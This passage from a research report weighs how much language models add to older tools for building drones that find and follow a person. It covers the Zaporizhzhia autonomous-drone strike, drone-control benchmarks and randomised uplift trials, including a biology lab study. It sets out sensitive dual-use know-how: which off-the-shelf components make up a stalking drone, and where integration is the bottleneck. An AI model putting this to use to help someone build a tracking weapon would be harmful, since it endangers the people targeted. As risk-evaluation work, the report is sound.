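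They believe the drone worked in two stages, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. An operator programmed it to fly to a chosen place, and it could use stored images of the terrain to stay on course. As it approached, it selected the final target by itself, using software trained to recognise certain objects. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the objects were reportedly propane tanks, and that the drone failed to steer around a building and exploded before it reached them, killing the victims.

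The investigators concluded from several observations that no human was controlling the drone at the end. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Each of the two wrecks that officials showed to reporters contained a small commercial computer costing a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read which kinds of object it was programmed to detect. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also describes the program as object-recognition software.

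No account of the strike mentions a language model. The investigators describe only a vision system that recognises a fixed set of objects, and a language model would have had no obvious use on board. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) argues that Russia developed the drone despite lagging behind in general models, by investing in narrower uses of machine learning. Russian engineers may have used a language model to help write the software, which the wreckage would not reveal.

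Some of the coverage could mislead readers on this point. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Amnesty International and Access Now on the dangers of using language models to generate and rank targets. Their statement is about military AI in general and is not evidence about this drone. Dubow writes that the drone "determined targets on its own", which is true of the last stretch of the flight but omits the operator who sent it to a petrol station.

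The evidence comes from only one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, as Yildirim notes. The newspaper's photographs show wreckage from other drones in the attack, not from the one that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* mentions a United Nations report that a drone may already have attacked militia fighters by itself in Libya in 2020, though it is hard to prove that no human was involved.

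The Zaporizhzhia case shows that older vision tools can contribute to deaths outside a demonstration. It does not show that an amateur could do the same, because a state at war can put far more into a weapon than a cheap computer, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May.

### The inventory so far

The table sets out what these cases establish. "Unknown" means that none of them supplies the figure.

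| Function | Performance | Cost and build time | Skill of those who did it | Outside a demonstration | How many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | Good enough for a drone to fly at people | "A few hours", by the builders' account | Engineers | Works in consumer drones; error rate unknown | Many buyers, few documented builders |
| Recognising a face | Known faces at up to 10 metres; about 200 milliseconds per picture in 2017 | $1.50 per 1,000 pictures in 2017; build time unknown | Programmers | Unknown | At least three documented builds |
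| Following a selected person | Follows someone walking, driving or swimming | Comes with the drone; no building | Using a phone app | In everyday use; failure rate unknown | Buyers of these drones; number unknown |
| Transcribing a command | Better than its builder expected, near loud propellers | $4 per 1,000 requests in 2017; build time unknown | Programmers | Unknown on drones | Several documented builds |
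| Steering | From turning on the spot to avoiding obstacles | $200 for a simple drone in 2017; a college course to build one | Programmers and students; little for buyers | Crashes in a living room and in Zaporizhzhia | Many buyers, fewer builders |

Judging by the table, the invented figure of 30 successes in 100 may be too low for the drone in the park. The operator is allowed to select the neighbour, the budget might cover a drone with a tracking mode, and a month is plenty of time to learn an app. If the true figure is higher, a new language model can add less. For a drone that has to find the neighbour by itself, 30 would look far too high. Programmers have shown that the parts exist, but the table contains no case of an untrained person putting them together.

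### Experts, novices and existence proofs

Biewald's drone and the one that Wenus and Lukoszko built show that such a drone can be built, but they don't provide a success rate for anyone, let alone for people who cannot program. The worst mistake with this kind of evidence is to infer from an expert's success that a novice would face no barrier.

Suppose 40 engineers and 160 beginners each try to build a drone that finds a particular face. Nine engineers and one beginner succeed, and all ten post videos. A viewer sees ten successes and no failures, and can't tell from the videos that 22.5% of the engineers succeeded but fewer than 1% of the beginners did.

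One reason to be suspicious of a claim that older tools suffice is that nobody has counted the failed attempts. Failures usually leave no trace unless they are spectacular. Andy Baker's autonomous drone, for example, caught fire during an indoor demonstration at a birthday party for the Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer. Baker had no experience of drones when he started working with the Raspberry Pi shortly after its first release in 2012, according to Raspberry Pi's *Autonomous drones (only slightly flammable)*. His story shows that a newcomer could get as far as a public demonstration before language models were common, though the demonstration might fail.

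Another sign is a headline that presents an expert builder as an ordinary person. A claim like "built in hours" reflects the builder's skill as well as the difficulty of the task. A demonstration in a controlled room should also raise doubts. A garage has no wind or strangers, and the friends whose faces the drone is meant to find will probably stand still.

Much work can remain after an idea has been proved. The American company Fortem Technologies makes a drone, guided mainly by radar, that catches other drones in a net. Its co-founder Adam Robertson told Undark that turning software for avoiding aircraft into software for chasing them was almost as simple as changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Fortem then needed several generations of the machine and thousands of tests, over farmland, beside water and at military sites, partly so that it could tell a drone from a bird. A stalker or an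 attacker might accept much lower reliability than a company with military customers, so novices would not need to match all of that effort, but they would still need to make the drone work more than once.

Expert demonstrations still matter because experts can make their work available to others. Torr's ten-part guide made Biewald's project easier to repeat, and DJI put tracking into a product that requires no programming. Wenus kept his code private, so his project remained about as hard for others as before. When an expert succeeds, the researcher should therefore check what novices can now copy or buy, and update the inventory when that changes.

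### Forgetting the older tools

The opposite error is to ignore older tools because a new demonstration looks striking. The chasing drone of 2024 understandably alarmed people, but its functions already existed. Biewald's drone had looked for known faces by early 2017, DJI's drones were following people by 2020, and Microsoft was teaching developers to make a drone follow a face in 2021. Restricting language models in response to the 2024 drone would have left all of those tools in place.

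Older software could also interpret loosely worded orders like the one given to the voice-controlled rifle, though this can look like something only a language model could do. A commenter on DIY Drones described a Microsoft service that was more flexible than a fixed list of phrases and could learn a type of request from about ten examples. When the speech software misheard "for" and transcribed an order as "look board chris", the service could still identify it as a request for the drone to look for a person, and extract the name.

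Somebody still had to decide in advance which types of request the machine would accept and connect each one to an action. A language model has a real advantage because it can accept requests that nobody listed, but this advantage is much smaller than the one it has over a smart speaker that knows one phrase. A researcher who had left the intermediate service out of the inventory would have credited the model with the whole difference between the smart speaker and the model.

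## Finding which part of the system the language model supplies

An inventory of older tools shows what people could do without a language model. To apply it to a particular system that includes a model, a researcher also has to know what the model does in that system. This is easy to get wrong, because the model is usually the newest part and people tend to credit it with what the other parts do.

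### The substitution test

The substitution test checks one function at a time. It resembles an ablation study in machine learning, in which researchers remove a component and measure how much worse the system performs. Here they replace the component instead, because someone without a language model would use another tool for that function.

The researcher first lists the machine's functions, such as detecting a person or steering, and notes whether an older tool, a language model or a human performs each one. For each function the model performs, they replace the model with the best older tool from the inventory, leave everything else unchanged and run the same task again. They record how far the success rate falls, how much slower the machine becomes, which requests it no longer accepts, and how much work it took to fit the replacement. They then put the model back before testing the next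 function. On the voice-controlled rifle, for example, the main loss would be the ability to follow orders that no programmer had anticipated.

The size of the loss depends partly on the rest of the machine. Suppose a machine succeeds only when all its functions work, and that they fail independently of each other. If the model performs one function correctly with probability p, the older tool does so with probability q, and all the other functions together work with probability r, then

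loss = (p − q) × r

With p = 0.9, q = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the loss is 6 percentage points. If someone improves the other functions until r reaches 0.9, the loss rises to 18 points. A model can look easy to replace only because another part of the system often fails, so the researcher should repeat the test when that part improves. The loss is negative if the older tool does the job better.

### Steering the machine or writing its software

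A language model can contribute to a machine in two ways. It can control the machine as it operates, repeatedly taking in a picture and choosing the next movement. Or it can write software beforehand that runs without it. A drone flying on such software would fly the same way even if its owner closed their account with the model's developer before take-off.

The right replacement for the model depends on its role. If the model steers, the researcher can swap in another steering program and compare the flights. If the model wrote the software, the alternatives are a person who can program, existing software, or a finished product. Without the model, the work may then take weeks longer, or more people may give up, while the successful flights look the same.

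The software that models write for drones does not have to be new. *DroneBench* sets models four tasks from the traditional engineering of self-flying machines. It envisages that machines will write most control software and that the software will still rely on "simple techniques". Recent models succeed at more than half of its tasks. Burke (2025), in *Robot builds a robot's brain*, went further and had a model write all the code for a system that commands a drone, then demonstrated the system on a real drone in flight. Burke works in a university department of electrical engineering and computer science, so the demonstration shows only that an expert can do this with a model.

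### Project Pilot and Drone-Bench

In July 2026 Anthropic and its research partner Andon Labs published *Project Pilot*, a much more detailed test of models in the second role. A small drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs turned this job into a benchmark called Drone-Bench, in which AI agents write the drone's software. Andon Labs ran the tests itself and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's Claude models had trained on the answers.

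The benchmark has five subtasks. In *reconstruct*, the software turns videos of the office into a three-dimensional model and then into a flat map of obstacles. In *localise*, it compares the drone's current view with pictures from known positions to locate the drone on that map. In *navigate*, it plans a path between rooms and corrects the drone's course. In *detect*, it picks out the target in the drone's video using a photograph of the target's face, and in *follow*, it keeps them in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance.

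Andon Labs recreated each subtask in simulation so that a model could attempt it many times without a real drone. Its staff set the standard by solving every subtask with coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. They combined these solutions and flew a real drone through the whole job. A model completes a subtask if its software does at least as well as theirs. The staff were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so the standard is roughly what capable people with modern tools can achieve with reasonable effort.

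Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Newer models generally got further on every subtask. They did best at detecting and following, and worst at reconstructing and localising. Fable 5 was the strongest model and beat the baseline on four subtasks in its best runs, but the best score any model achieved on reconstruction was about 47% of the baseline. Reconstruction was therefore the *bottleneck*, the step that still stops most attempts as the others become easier.

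Flights with a real drone showed how weakness in one subtask can cause others to fail. Fable 5's software stayed closer to the person than Andon Labs' own software did. But errors in its map caused errors in localisation and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway. The software could follow someone in the same room but could not search for them in another.

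Anthropic and Andon Labs acknowledge that the drones flew slowly, that the tests used only one floor plan and a few people, and that nobody tested the software outdoors in a crowd. A stalker in a park would not need an office map but would have to deal with trees, wind and strangers, which the benchmark leaves out. Project Pilot is better evidence of how well models can write this kind of software than of how dangerous the resulting drones would be.

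### Best runs and average runs

Fable 5 reached the baseline on four of the five subtasks at least once in ten simulated runs, but its average performance reached it on only three. That average was about as good as the best single runs of earlier models at the start of 2026, so consistent performance lagged about six months behind the best performance.

Scoring a model by its best of ten is generous, because a model with a one-in-five chance of passing a subtask on each attempt would pass at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

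Whether a model's best run or its average matters more depends on the model's role. Someone who uses a model to write software can ask for ten programs, throw away nine bad ones and keep using the tenth, so the best run is a fair guide to what they can get through repeated attempts. A model that steers a drone has to perform well on every flight, so its average is the better guide.

Keeping the best program requires knowing which one it is. Drone-Bench scored every submission, but a hobbyist might learn that a program is bad only when the drone crashes. Fable 5 did some of this checking itself. In one run it built a simplified simulation of the room to catch mistakes before it submitted its program. In another it used the lines between the floor tiles to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. A beginner would probably not think of either step, though a good engineer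 would take both without being told.

### Replacing the model in Project Pilot

The first step of the substitution test is trivial here because the drone flies on finished software, without a language model steering it. The remaining question is whether older software could replace the programs the model wrote. Anthropic and Andon Labs state that known algorithms exist for all five subtasks.

Companies had also combined several of these functions in consumer products. MIT Technology Review's *Drones that dodge obstacles without guidance can pursue you like paparazzi* (2018) describes a $2,499 drone with 13 cameras that followed a person at speed while steering itself through complicated surroundings. IEEE Spectrum's *Camera Drone Could Be a Robot Command Center* describes a drone that used its cameras to work out its own position and recognised faces and bodies to keep a chosen person in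 the frame.

| Subtask | Best models by July 2026 | What older tools offer instead | Likely loss if they replace the model's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | About 47% of the baseline | Known mapping methods | None; probably a gain |
| Localise | At the baseline in the best runs | Drones that work out their own position | Small, after adaptation to the office |
| Navigate | At the baseline in the best runs | Drones that avoid obstacles by themselves | Small for avoiding obstacles; unknown for planning a route between rooms |
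| Detect | Above the baseline | Face recognition from photographs, as on the $200 drone of 2017 | Small; somewhat worse detection |
| Follow | Above the baseline | The tracking modes of consumer drones | Small; perhaps a looser pursuit |

The last column is an estimate, since nobody has published such a replacement for Drone-Bench. If it is roughly right, no single subtask depends on a language model. The model was the weak part in reconstruction, and Anthropic and Andon Labs expect the whole job to suddenly become feasible once a model can also do this step.

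The model's main contribution was integration. According to Anthropic and Andon Labs, the hard part for a model is understanding the problem, finding existing resources that could solve it, adapting them to the situation and carrying out the mission in real time. The earlier inventory suggested that this work stops beginners more than any missing component does.

Yet in Drone-Bench, Andon Labs did part of the integration before the models began. It split the job into five manageable pieces, provided pictures with known positions and built simulations that scored each attempt. Someone starting with only the idea of a drone that finds a person would have none of this unless a model could produce it. When all five pieces had to work together on the real drone, Fable 5's software failed. The evidence is therefore strong that models can adapt known methods to a well-defined subtask, but weaker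 that they can divide up the whole job or combine the results.

### The story that reached the public

NBC covered the evaluation in August 2026. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* relays the story. It describes a drone that "stalks its human target around the house", gliding through doorways and steering around lamps, and says that widely available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies wrote the drone's programs.

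The headline correctly identifies the model's role, since AI wrote code and did not fly the drone, but readers could easily conclude that a model did the whole job alone. In Project Pilot, Andon Labs' staff worked with coding agents to write the software that completed the whole job, and the best model working alone sent the drone into a wall. The published tests were run in an office rather than a house. The $100 is the price of a drone and doesn't include the work of the experts who designed the subtasks and knew what a working solution looked like.

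One rough substitution test is to replace "AI" in the headline with "a programmer". The new headline would still be disturbing, but it would describe something that had been feasible for years. The new part might be that non-programmers can now do it, but Drone-Bench tested AI models rather than people, so it didn't measure this.

### When the model steers

Andon Labs also considered having the model steer. In the discussion of its announcement, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, a reader thought the five subtasks were too structured. The reader argued that a person asked to find someone in a building would start walking and avoid obstacles on the way, rather than map the building first. Andon Labs replied that the alternative was to let a model choose one small movement at a time, which it had found "way too slow to follow anyone", and that the models were also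 "really bad at this".

The reply covers only one alternative. The consumer drone of 2018 avoided obstacles as it met them, without a language model or a map of the area made beforehand. So the reader's idea was sound, but older software was a better way to carry it out.

In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) asked Claude to find a particular picture on the wall of a room and centre it in the drone camera's view. He reported on 5 December 2026 that each step took about nine seconds: half a second to get an image, a tenth of a second to estimate distances, 5.6 seconds for Claude to decide what to do, and another two or three seconds for the drone to move.

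The drone's target was a picture on a wall, which doesn't move. Each step took about nine seconds, in which someone walking at an ordinary pace would cover about 13 metres and could leave the room. Even if Claude had answered instantly, each step would have taken around three seconds, long enough to walk four or five metres. A faster model alone would not let this system pursue someone, because the drone also stops at each step to take a new picture and receive a new command.

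The project also shows how several kinds of software can share the work. Claude chose the drone's movements, a separate vision model estimated distances, a safety program blocked any movement that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle, and another program checked whether Claude had really found the picture. According to Gorpynich, the records of each step also helped Claude work on the surrounding software, so a researcher who replaced Claude only as the pilot would miss its work as a programmer. Gorpynich shows videos of the drone but gives no success rate, and he calls the project rudimentary.

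Tests on other robots support the same conclusion. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave models control of simulated and real robots through several kinds of interface. They estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, while models made one decision every two and a half to five seconds. To remove speed as an obstacle, they paused the simulator while each model produced its next decision. The scores for direct control were still poor, even though they are close to a best case. With a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the best model completed 5.5% of its tasks.

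Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 lagged well behind the leading Claude models when they had to control a four-legged robot's motors directly, but the controllers they wrote balanced the robot about as well as the Claude models' controllers did. Testing only direct control would have ranked Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 much too low.

Berman and colleagues also ran something close to a substitution test. They paired each language model with a smaller network trained to turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements of the arm. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement the network proposed. On 40 familiar tasks, every pair did worse than the network by itself. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled the network too often.

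The result changed on three new tasks, none of which the network could complete alone. Some of the language models helped, and Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the tasks. A specialised tool is hard to beat at the job it was made for, so a language model adds more when the job changes. This probably holds for the older tools in the inventory too, although the network is more general than they are because it follows written instructions. A substitution test that uses only familiar tasks will understate the language model's contribution.

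The interface also affects the score. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that reported which object it was pointing at and how far away that object was, the model's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The model had not changed, so a low score may reflect how a model was connected to a machine rather than what the model can do.

### Slow targets and fast walkers

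One set of drone tests seems to contradict Andon Labs' remark about speed. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the DroneCATS benchmark, in which a model picks a point in the drone's picture to fly towards, turns the drone, stops to think or declares that it has arrived. An ordinary rule-based program converts these choices into flight. In simulation, the best of ten models succeeded in 64% of attempts overall, and another model reached a moving target in 70% of the attempts where the target was visible from the start.

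However, the moving targets travelled at only 0.3 metres a second outdoors, about a fifth of walking pace, and half that indoors. If a model took 3.5 seconds to respond, an outdoor target would move about a metre in that time, and the model succeeded if it declared its arrival within five metres of the target. The flight program also kept the drone below ordinary walking pace. DroneCATS is therefore consistent with a steering model being too slow to follow a person walking normally.

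In real flight, the radio links added enough delay that the larger models usually failed to reach even slow-moving targets. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a stationary target in nine of ten flights but a moving one in none of ten. Claude Opus 5 reached a moving target in two of ten. A much smaller model, which Park and colleagues had trained further on drone movements, responded in 0.6 seconds and succeeded in five of ten. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with speed mattering more than general ability.

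The small model is still a language model, since it kept its general abilities after the extra training. Park and colleagues did not include an ordinary tracking program among the ten, although it would have been the most useful comparison for a substitution test. The tracking modes on consumer drones would very likely have performed best on the moving targets visible from the start.

Delay is only part of the difficulty. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on MissionBench, a set of simulated drone missions such as reading a car's number plate or patrolling a road. They limited the number of actions rather than the time, so slowness did not lower a model's score. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 34.8% of the missions, against 84.4% for people. The exact gap is uncertain because the human figure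 comes from only five participants, some of whom flew by keyboard instead of choosing one action at a time, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The *MissionBench* project page shows some typical failures, in which models declared success before reaching the target, stopped near it but facing the wrong way, or drifted back and forth until they ran out of actions. Older flight software routinely holds a position, so a designer could use it for that part of the job.

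These scores will soon be out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 8.9% of the same missions, about a quarter of its successor's score, and newer models may well beat both. For now, an older tool can replace a language model most easily in steering, at least when the task is to keep a visible person in view.

### Giving orders to other machines

Language models are harder to replace when they give orders than when they control movements directly. Another part of DroneCATS compared two ways of using a model with four simulated drones. In one, the model chose every movement of all four drones. In the other, it wrote short orders for four copies of a faster model, each of which flew one drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of attempts when it flew the drones itself and in 93% when it gave orders. Its slowness mattered less when it gave orders because the drones kept moving while it planned.

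In the hardest of these tasks, the drones had to read numbers on three signs, and the commanding model had to add them and send a drone down the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts, while no other model succeeded in more than four.

A programmer could write ordinary software to solve this puzzle, but only after learning what the puzzle was. If the researcher replaced the commanding model with such a program, the success rate on this one task might not fall, but the machine would be useless for the next instruction. A substitution test should therefore also record which requests the machine can no longer handle. This loss may be unimportant to a stalker who wants a drone to do one thing, but it would matter more to someone who commands many machines and keeps changing the orders.

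### Parts that are easy to replace and hard to join

Replacing one function at a time can hide the language model's most important contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 untrained people can get a drone to find their neighbour autonomously when a language model writes and connects its software. If a researcher replaces only the model's face-recognition code with a ready-made program, 19 people succeed. Replacing only the code for following leaves 20 successes, and replacing only the code for steering leaves 18. These losses total only 3 people, so the model seems to contribute almost nothing.

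The researcher then removes the model completely and gives people the same three ready-made programs. Only 2 people now succeed, for a total loss of 18. Most of the 15 losses that didn't show up in the separate tests probably occur because people now have to join the parts without the model. In each separate test, the model could still connect the replacement to everything else.

The substitution test therefore needs a final run in which people have all the older parts but no language model, either in the machine or on the computer they use to build it. On the $200 drone of 2017, most of the speech-control code was for getting sound to the recognition service, a job that a list of functions would have left out.

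It also matters who fits the replacements. If the question is about beginners, beginners should fit them, or the researcher should at least record the skill and time the fitting took.

Manufacturers of finished products have already joined the parts, so the researcher should also try replacing the whole machine with the nearest product on sale. For Project Pilot, a consumer drone that follows a chosen person would cover much of the last two subtasks, and the main loss would be the ability to search other rooms. Whether that loss matters depends on the harm. It would make little difference to a would-be stalker who can point out a neighbour in the park.

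### A baseline built with coding agents

Drone-Bench cannot measure how much language models add to older tools, because Andon Labs used language models to build the baseline. A model that scores 100% has matched a team of AI experts with coding agents. The published scores do not establish whether programmers with the same amount of time and no language model would have reached 95% of that standard or only 30%, so the model could have added very little for them or a great deal.

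Anthropic and Andon Labs chose this baseline because, they argue, work by humans alone reflects less and less how people really write software. They state that their standard is not what people can do without AI. The choice makes sense for their question, which is when models working alone will match a realistic team. They expect that people will then face real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost. A legislator who wants to know how much language models have added to the risk of stalking needs a different comparison.

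Andon Labs, or anyone else with access to the benchmark, could measure a baseline without a language model fairly cheaply. They could ask programmers to attempt the five subtasks using only older tools, and score the results on the existing scale. They could also recruit beginners and give only half of them a model. The simulations already exist, so the tests would not require flying a drone at a real person. Anthropic compared groups with and without AI in Project Fetch, its earlier experiment with a robot dog.

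## Testing people with and without the model

To find out how many more people can now build a drone that finds and follows someone, researchers need a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. If people chose for themselves, those who used the model might also be more determined or better with computers, which would make the model look more useful than it is.

### A stuffed bear instead of a neighbour

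Researchers can't ask volunteers to stalk anyone, so they need a harmless task that requires similar skills. For a drone that finds a particular person by itself, they could ask each participant to make a small wheeled robot pick out one stuffed bear among several, then follow that bear around a gym while an assistant pulls it along. The participant would have to get software to detect, recognise and follow the bear, and connect it to the robot's steering. A trial is less urgent for the easier case, in which the operator points out the person at the start, because people can already buy drones that follow someone this way.

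*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and explains what makes a good task. The task should be safe, resemble what a real wrongdoer would have to do, and give results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. It should also divide into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. The bear task meets most of these conditions, though a gym is easier than a park because it has no wind or trees.

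They also recommend a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, and suggest making it harder with obstacles such as a short time limit or mislabelled samples. This makes any effect of the model easier to see. But it would be a mistake where older tools may already suffice, because researchers could keep changing the task until the older tools failed. Researchers should base the task on the harm and accept that many people may succeed without the model.

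The participants should match the person in the original question, an adult who has never programmed. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), points out that researchers can't recruit terrorists and have to decide which of their characteristics matter. Researchers have the same problem with stalkers. Obsessive persistence may matter as much as technical skill, and it is much harder to recruit for.

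Before assigning people to groups, the researchers should test each person's programming ability and ask about their experience with AI. They can then randomise within bands of similar people, so that no group ends up with most of the skilled programmers by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which draws on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 people.

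Everyone should get the same amount of time, perhaps 20 three-hour evenings to match the month in the original question, although the limit chosen will affect the result. Before the first evening, the researchers should publish one main measure of success. For example, the robot might have to stay within two metres of the right bear for nine minutes out of ten, in two of three attempts. Whoever scores the attempts should not know which group each participant is in.

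The Los Alamos trial shows why researchers should choose the measure in advance. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed every step. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. The gap is 40 percentage points on the first measure and 20 on the other two, and with so few people either could be due to chance. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, so the figures may overstate what either group could do without help.

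It also helps to watch people work and record their screens. In an earlier version of the Los Alamos test, volunteers used ChatGPT by voice and video, and its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment didn't have. A count of successes would not have revealed this. With the robot, observers might notice that most people fail while connecting the software to the motors.

### Why this trial needs three groups

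The Los Alamos trial, like many trials of this kind, had only two groups, so it can't separate the model's contribution from that of older tools. A model may help mainly by recommending an existing tracking program, and someone who already had that program might have done just as well without the model.

The robot trial therefore needs one group with web search only, a second that also has a prepared kit of older tools, and a third that has web search, the kit and the language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the first group succeed, 20% of the second and 40% of the third.

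| Comparison | Difference in success | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kit group minus web-search group | 15 points | What ready access to older tools adds to web search |
| Model group minus kit group | 20 points | What the language model adds to older tools |
| Model group minus web-search group | 35 points | Both contributions together |

Without the kit group, researchers would attribute the whole 35-point gain to the model, although people could have gained 15 of those points without it.

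The result depends heavily on what goes into the kit. The model has little to add if the researchers connect the programs beforehand, and it looks indispensable if they hand over undocumented code. A fair kit contains the tools from the inventory that an ordinary person could get, with the instructions that normally come with them. Someone with no stake in the result should assemble it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accepts an alternative tool as a comparison, as long as the researchers justify the choice.

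The model group needs the kit as well. Without it, the trial would measure whether the model is better than the kit, and not how much the model adds to it. Researchers with enough money could measure both by adding a fourth group with the model but no kit.

### Two teams and two robot dogs

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (November 2025) is probably the closest published experiment to the robot and the bear. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its own researchers and engineers into two teams of four and gave them a day to get four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. None was a robotics expert, though a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions at school. One team could use Claude, and the other had the internet but no Claude.

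The teams first got used to the robots by steering them with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to drive it to the ball. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. A follow-up also titled *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that four of these tasks took a total of 181 minutes with Claude and 361 without. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself, but the Claude team's could find it, walk to it and move it around.

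Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, rejected the easiest method, and still had no connection by lunch. One member kept working on the lidar and succeeded only near the end of the day. The builder of the $200 drone had run into a similar problem.

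Once the team without Claude had a video feed, it was faster than the Claude team at writing the driving program and at working out where the robot was relative to its earlier positions. But its driving program relied on occasional still pictures, while the Claude team took longer and produced live video and a program that was much easier to use. The Claude team had nearly finished working out the robot's position when it found that its coordinates were flipped. It switched to another approach, which failed, and then went back to correct the mistake. It wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects.

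The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one team in each condition. Four people who share their ideas count as one observation, and the tasks depend on each other, since a team that can't connect to its robot can't do much else. With so few teams, chance differences between them could not average out. The Claude team happened to get a standalone controller for the first phase, while the other team had to download a phone app. The Claude team also got a green ball, which its software at first failed to detect on green artificial grass. At one point its robot charged towards the other team's table and an organiser had to grab it, which suggests that teams should work in separate rooms.

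The same problem affects the statistics. Anthropic analysed recordings of the teams' conversations and found more negative emotion in the team without Claude, with a p-value of 0.0017, meaning that a gap at least this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference. But with four people on each team, the test Anthropic used can't produce a p-value below about 0.02. Anthropic must have counted something more numerous than people, such as stretches of conversation, and these are not independent when they come from the same team on the same day.

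Two other flaws probably pushed the result in opposite directions. The organisers took pity on the team without Claude and gave it a hint about connecting to the robot. This probably made Claude look less useful, because the team might otherwise have completed far fewer than six tasks. Every participant also normally used Claude daily, which probably made it look more useful. Members of the team without it said that losing it felt strange, and some felt that their coding skills had become less sharp. Anthropic expects that people less familiar with AI would show a smaller difference. Nobody can tell from one experiment which flaw had the larger effect.

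Project Fetch is decent evidence that a model can help technically skilled people connect to unfamiliar hardware. But it had no group with a kit of older tools and no participants close to being complete beginners, so it can't be used to estimate how much a model adds to older tools for someone who can't program.

### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that same summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen for safety. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the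 internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Hong and colleagues' design avoids most of the problems of Project Fetch. They registered the main outcome before the work began, and an independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They worked alone, and the two groups used separate spaces. The staff who tested the samples received them mixed together under coded names, so they could not tell which group a sample came from.

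The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

| Task | Difference with models, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells (central) | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA (central) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
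| Producing a harmless virus (central) | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the interval for every difference includes zero. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a larger difference that is statistically significant by itself. That result calls for some caution because it is one of many comparisons and excludes the people who dropped out.

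Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the people with the model than of those without it. These 21 results are weaker evidence than the count implies, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that models helped people get further even when they didn't finish.

The trial can't rule out that the models had an effect. The interval for the main outcome runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven, which would roughly double the internet group's success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

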